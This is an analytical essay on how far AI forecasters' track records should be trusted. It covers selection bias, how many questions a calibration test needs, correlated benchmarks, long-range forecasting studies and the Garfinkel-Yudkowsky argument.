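Jessica Taylor's yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, evaluates twelve forecasts about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. One person predicted that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. The only underestimate was Taylor's own, from 2023. She thought models might solve a certain word puzzle but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy.

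Taylor warns that people who expect impressive AI soon are more likely to make notable short-range forecasts. Suppose that half of all AI watchers expect too much and half too little, but the first half are four times as likely to post a forecast. Then 80% of the posted forecasts will be too high.

Collier came to nearly the opposite conclusion in her interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk. She had read on Twitter that the "crazy bullish futurists" had a better record on AI than the "sensible moderates". She thought this was right, which made her nervous because she was a moderate by instinct. Kokotajlo agreed. He conceded that Amodei and a few others had expected AGI by now, but said far more people had spent years dismissing it as science fiction.

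Both claims can be true, because Taylor graded specific forecasts about one year, while Kokotajlo compared general attitudes over a decade. Someone who calls AGI science fiction gives no date, so that mistake never appears in a collection like Taylor's. But Kokotajlo's comparison is selective too. His example of a successful futurist was Shane Legg, whose forecast of AGI in the late 2020s can't be confirmed yet. Hans Moravec, who was just as bullish and predicted AGI for 2010, is mentioned much less often.

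Comparing people who answered the same questions is fairer. By that comparison, the moderates did badly on benchmarks in 2022 but fairly well in 2025, so the bullish side has an advantage, but a less consistent one than the Twitter remark suggests. One of Taylor's readers proposed a program that would collect and score every forecast by about 100 prominent AI commentators. That would stop the collector from choosing which forecasts to include, although the commentators would still choose what to predict.

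Noticing only the winners of a survey is another kind of selection. The AI Digest leaderboard for 2025 lists 413 people. If that many people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, we should expect four or five to get at least nine right. Cotra had studied the subject for years, so her third place is probably not just luck, but a second good result would be much stronger evidence of skill than the first.

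### Twenty-nine independent questions

Suppose that we want to tell a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time from an overconfident one whose intervals contain it only 60% of the time. We accept a 5% risk of wrongly calling the first forecaster overconfident, and we want an 80% chance of catching the second. The standard formula for the number of questions is

*n* = ((*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁))²

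Here *p*₀ is 0.8 and *p*₁ is 0.6. The values of *z* come from the normal distribution, and are 1.645 for the 5% risk and 0.842 for the 80% chance. This gives

*n* = ((1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.490) / 0.2)² = 5.35² ≈ 29

In practice, we would collect 29 intervals and call the forecaster overconfident if ten or more missed. A well-calibrated forecaster would fail this test 4.9% of the time, and the overconfident one 79% of the time. The number of questions depends heavily on how overconfident the forecaster is:

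| Share of 80% intervals that really contain the result | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 70% | 109 |

Hardly any AI forecaster has 29 scored intervals, and the questions they have aren't independent. For example, OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified at the same time, so a forecaster who had underestimated it would have been too low on both. Epoch AI also finds that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with those on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability.

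If questions come in groups of *m* and the hits and misses within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many questions. With five benchmarks a year and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so the test needs 87 questions instead of 29, which would take more than 17 years. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, but even 0.2 would mean waiting more than ten years.

Forecasters can shorten the wait by answering less closely related questions, such as ones about chip production, court cases and opinion polls. Scoring how far each forecast was from the result also gives more information than counting hits and misses.

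It takes far fewer questions to show that a forecaster is unreliable when their forecasts are very confident. One forecaster in Taylor's collection wrote in 2025 that there was "zero chance" AI would fail to reach AGI by the end of 2026, and defined AGI as AI that can do all jobs. If AI can't do all jobs by then, that one question will refute the stated probability. A single correct forecast at 60% would be much weaker evidence that a forecaster is reliable.

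### When opponents make the same forecast

Even a long and accurate record can fail to settle a dispute. In the survey for 2025, Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030 with people who expected this later. The early group's mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014 and the late group's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would still appear 39% of the time.

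The early group did tend to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. That would have made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. But people can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores show about progress towards AI that can replace workers.

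Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% chance that agents will pass a test next year. The first also thinks that, if the agents pass, there is a 60% chance that AI will automate most office work within five years, while the second puts that chance at 10%. If the agents do pass, both forecasters deserve the same credit, because they gave the result the same probability. Their disagreement about office work is as large as before, and results on a hundred more benchmarks wouldn't reduce it if they gave those results the same probabilities too.

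Questions about use and consequences should separate the forecasters sooner. Erdil wrote in 2025 that full automation of remote work within ten years was plausible, because AI revenue growth would lead there if it continued without slowing, but he gave it only about a 30% chance. Revenue could therefore count against his view, although the survey's respondents, many of whom expected AGI soon, had underestimated it too.

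Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive at the speed the early group expects and more useful at the speed the late group expects. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly fits this, except that revenue grew faster than either group predicted. Revenue isn't the same as usefulness, though, and the result doesn't clearly favor either group.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar problem in its 2022 tournament. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions whose outcomes are known had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, including human extinction. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as everyone else, so relying on them doesn't lead to a particular answer. They may still be better at long-range forecasting, but nobody yet knows who is right about 2100.

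The tournament's next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. That will be a better test of medium-range skill, though it is only one question and depends on his judgment.

### From one year to twenty-five

Few long-range forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that old forecasts are often imprecise, and that even a precise one may depend on a statistic that nobody reliably collects by the time the forecast comes due.

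*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage at short range. This is some evidence that short-range skill carries over to longer-range forecasts, provided the subject is the same.

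The evidence is limited because it covers only two topics. Tetlock and colleagues also list small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for people to think. A single event could have changed the result, too. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon by 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated that lead. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a chance. AI changes quickly, so forecasting skill probably carries over less well.

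Their paper suggests a way to check forecasts without waiting for the outcome. If an event has a probability *f* each year, the chance that it happens within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Someone who gives a 10% chance of AGI each year should therefore give about 41% for the next five years. A forecaster who says 10% for next year and 15% for the next five years must expect the yearly chance to fall sharply, and ought to explain why.

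Older forecasts of AI look discouraging. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts often differed by fifty years, and a popular answer was 15 to 25 years from the time of the prediction. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed the same pattern.

The paper's other well-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, and several people appeared in both groups. In Armstrong's corrected figures, 54% of predictions by researchers working on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with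 47% by futurists, 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by everyone else. This difference could be because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

Their argument about feedback doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to be good at tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predicted human-level AI never found out. Armstrong and Sotala suggested making partial predictions along the way, so there would be some record to judge. Forecasters now do this every year with benchmarks and revenue, which should make them better at forecasting those but gives them no direct feedback on the date of AGI.

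### The argument over Yudkowsky

The longest public argument about how much a forecaster's record should count concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by 2022 was writing as if AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

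Garfinkel's main evidence was a series of confident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement reaching the same goal with a clever idea and very little computing power. Progress has instead required enormous amounts of computing power.

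Garfinkel openly called these examples cherry-picked. After reading the replies, he admitted that he should have explained how he chose them, and that he had not really defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserved. He still thought people should discuss the records of influential thinkers. He also maintained that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, because that person may have accepted it early out of overconfidence.

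His main critic in the comments replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that most people without embarrassing mistakes have never made a big claim. This is Taylor's selection problem in reverse, because people who say little look better when judged by a list of misses. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted to correct for that and still take his view seriously.

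In the critic's hypothetical example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind a research project and everyone else is 10% sure. Halving his figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the total weight produces a combined probability of 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. That is about twice the others' estimate, but the critic considered the difference too small to change most funding decisions.

Another reader objected that exact probabilities can matter a lot. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think that preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one future out of 10,000. Someone who is 50% sure should think it helps in half of them, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. The critic's correction would halve 99.99% to about 50% and remove almost the whole difference. But nobody knows whether halving is right, so the answer depends mostly on a number someone has to make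 up.

The critic is right that a badly overconfident person's arguments can still be worth hearing, because that person may have noticed something everyone else missed. But originality is a poor reason to adopt someone's probabilities, as Garfinkel argues. Garfinkel's list leaves out Yudkowsky's successes, so we can't use it to decide how much weight to give Yudkowsky, whose forecast for the Olympiad has since proved more accurate than Christiano's.

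### "Not infinite either"

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 essay should make her believe *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. He pointed out that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead but covers more technological change. The essay stopped at agents and assistants, while *AI 2027* adds large organisations of agents, AI that keeps learning on the job, completely new designs and an explosion in AI research.

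Suppose a reader gave the research explosion a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, before reading the essay. If the essay's success was three times as likely in a world where the explosion is coming as in one where it isn't, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If it was ten times as likely, the chance becomes 53%. Three seems much more reasonable than ten, and may still be too high, because someone like Erdil could have foreseen chatbots and agents without expecting an explosion.

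Kokotajlo suggested asking how strange the 2021 essay would have seemed to you in 2021, and comparing that with how strange *AI 2027* seems now. The comparison fairly shows that strangeness is weak evidence against a forecast. But strangeness is not evidence for a forecast either, since plenty of strange forecasts were wrong, including Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology.

### How to read a record

Suppose that somebody wins the AI Digest survey for 2026 and then publishes a date for AGI. A reader could judge how much the win should count like this:

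1. Look for all of the person's earlier dated forecasts, preferably in their own archive. Lists by admirers and critics both leave things out.
2. Separate capability, use and consequences, and separate next year from the next decade. An AGI date depends on all three, but most of the survey is about capability one year ahead.
3. Compare each answer with the group's median and with the trend on the day the person answered. Give credit only for the improvement.
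4. Count surprises instead of questions. If one model release decided four of the answers, treat them as little more than one.
5. Find someone respectable who expects AGI much later, and check what they forecast for the same questions. If the answers were similar, the win is no reason to prefer the earlier date.
6. Change your own odds by a modest factor, perhaps two, and spend the rest of your time on the person's argument.
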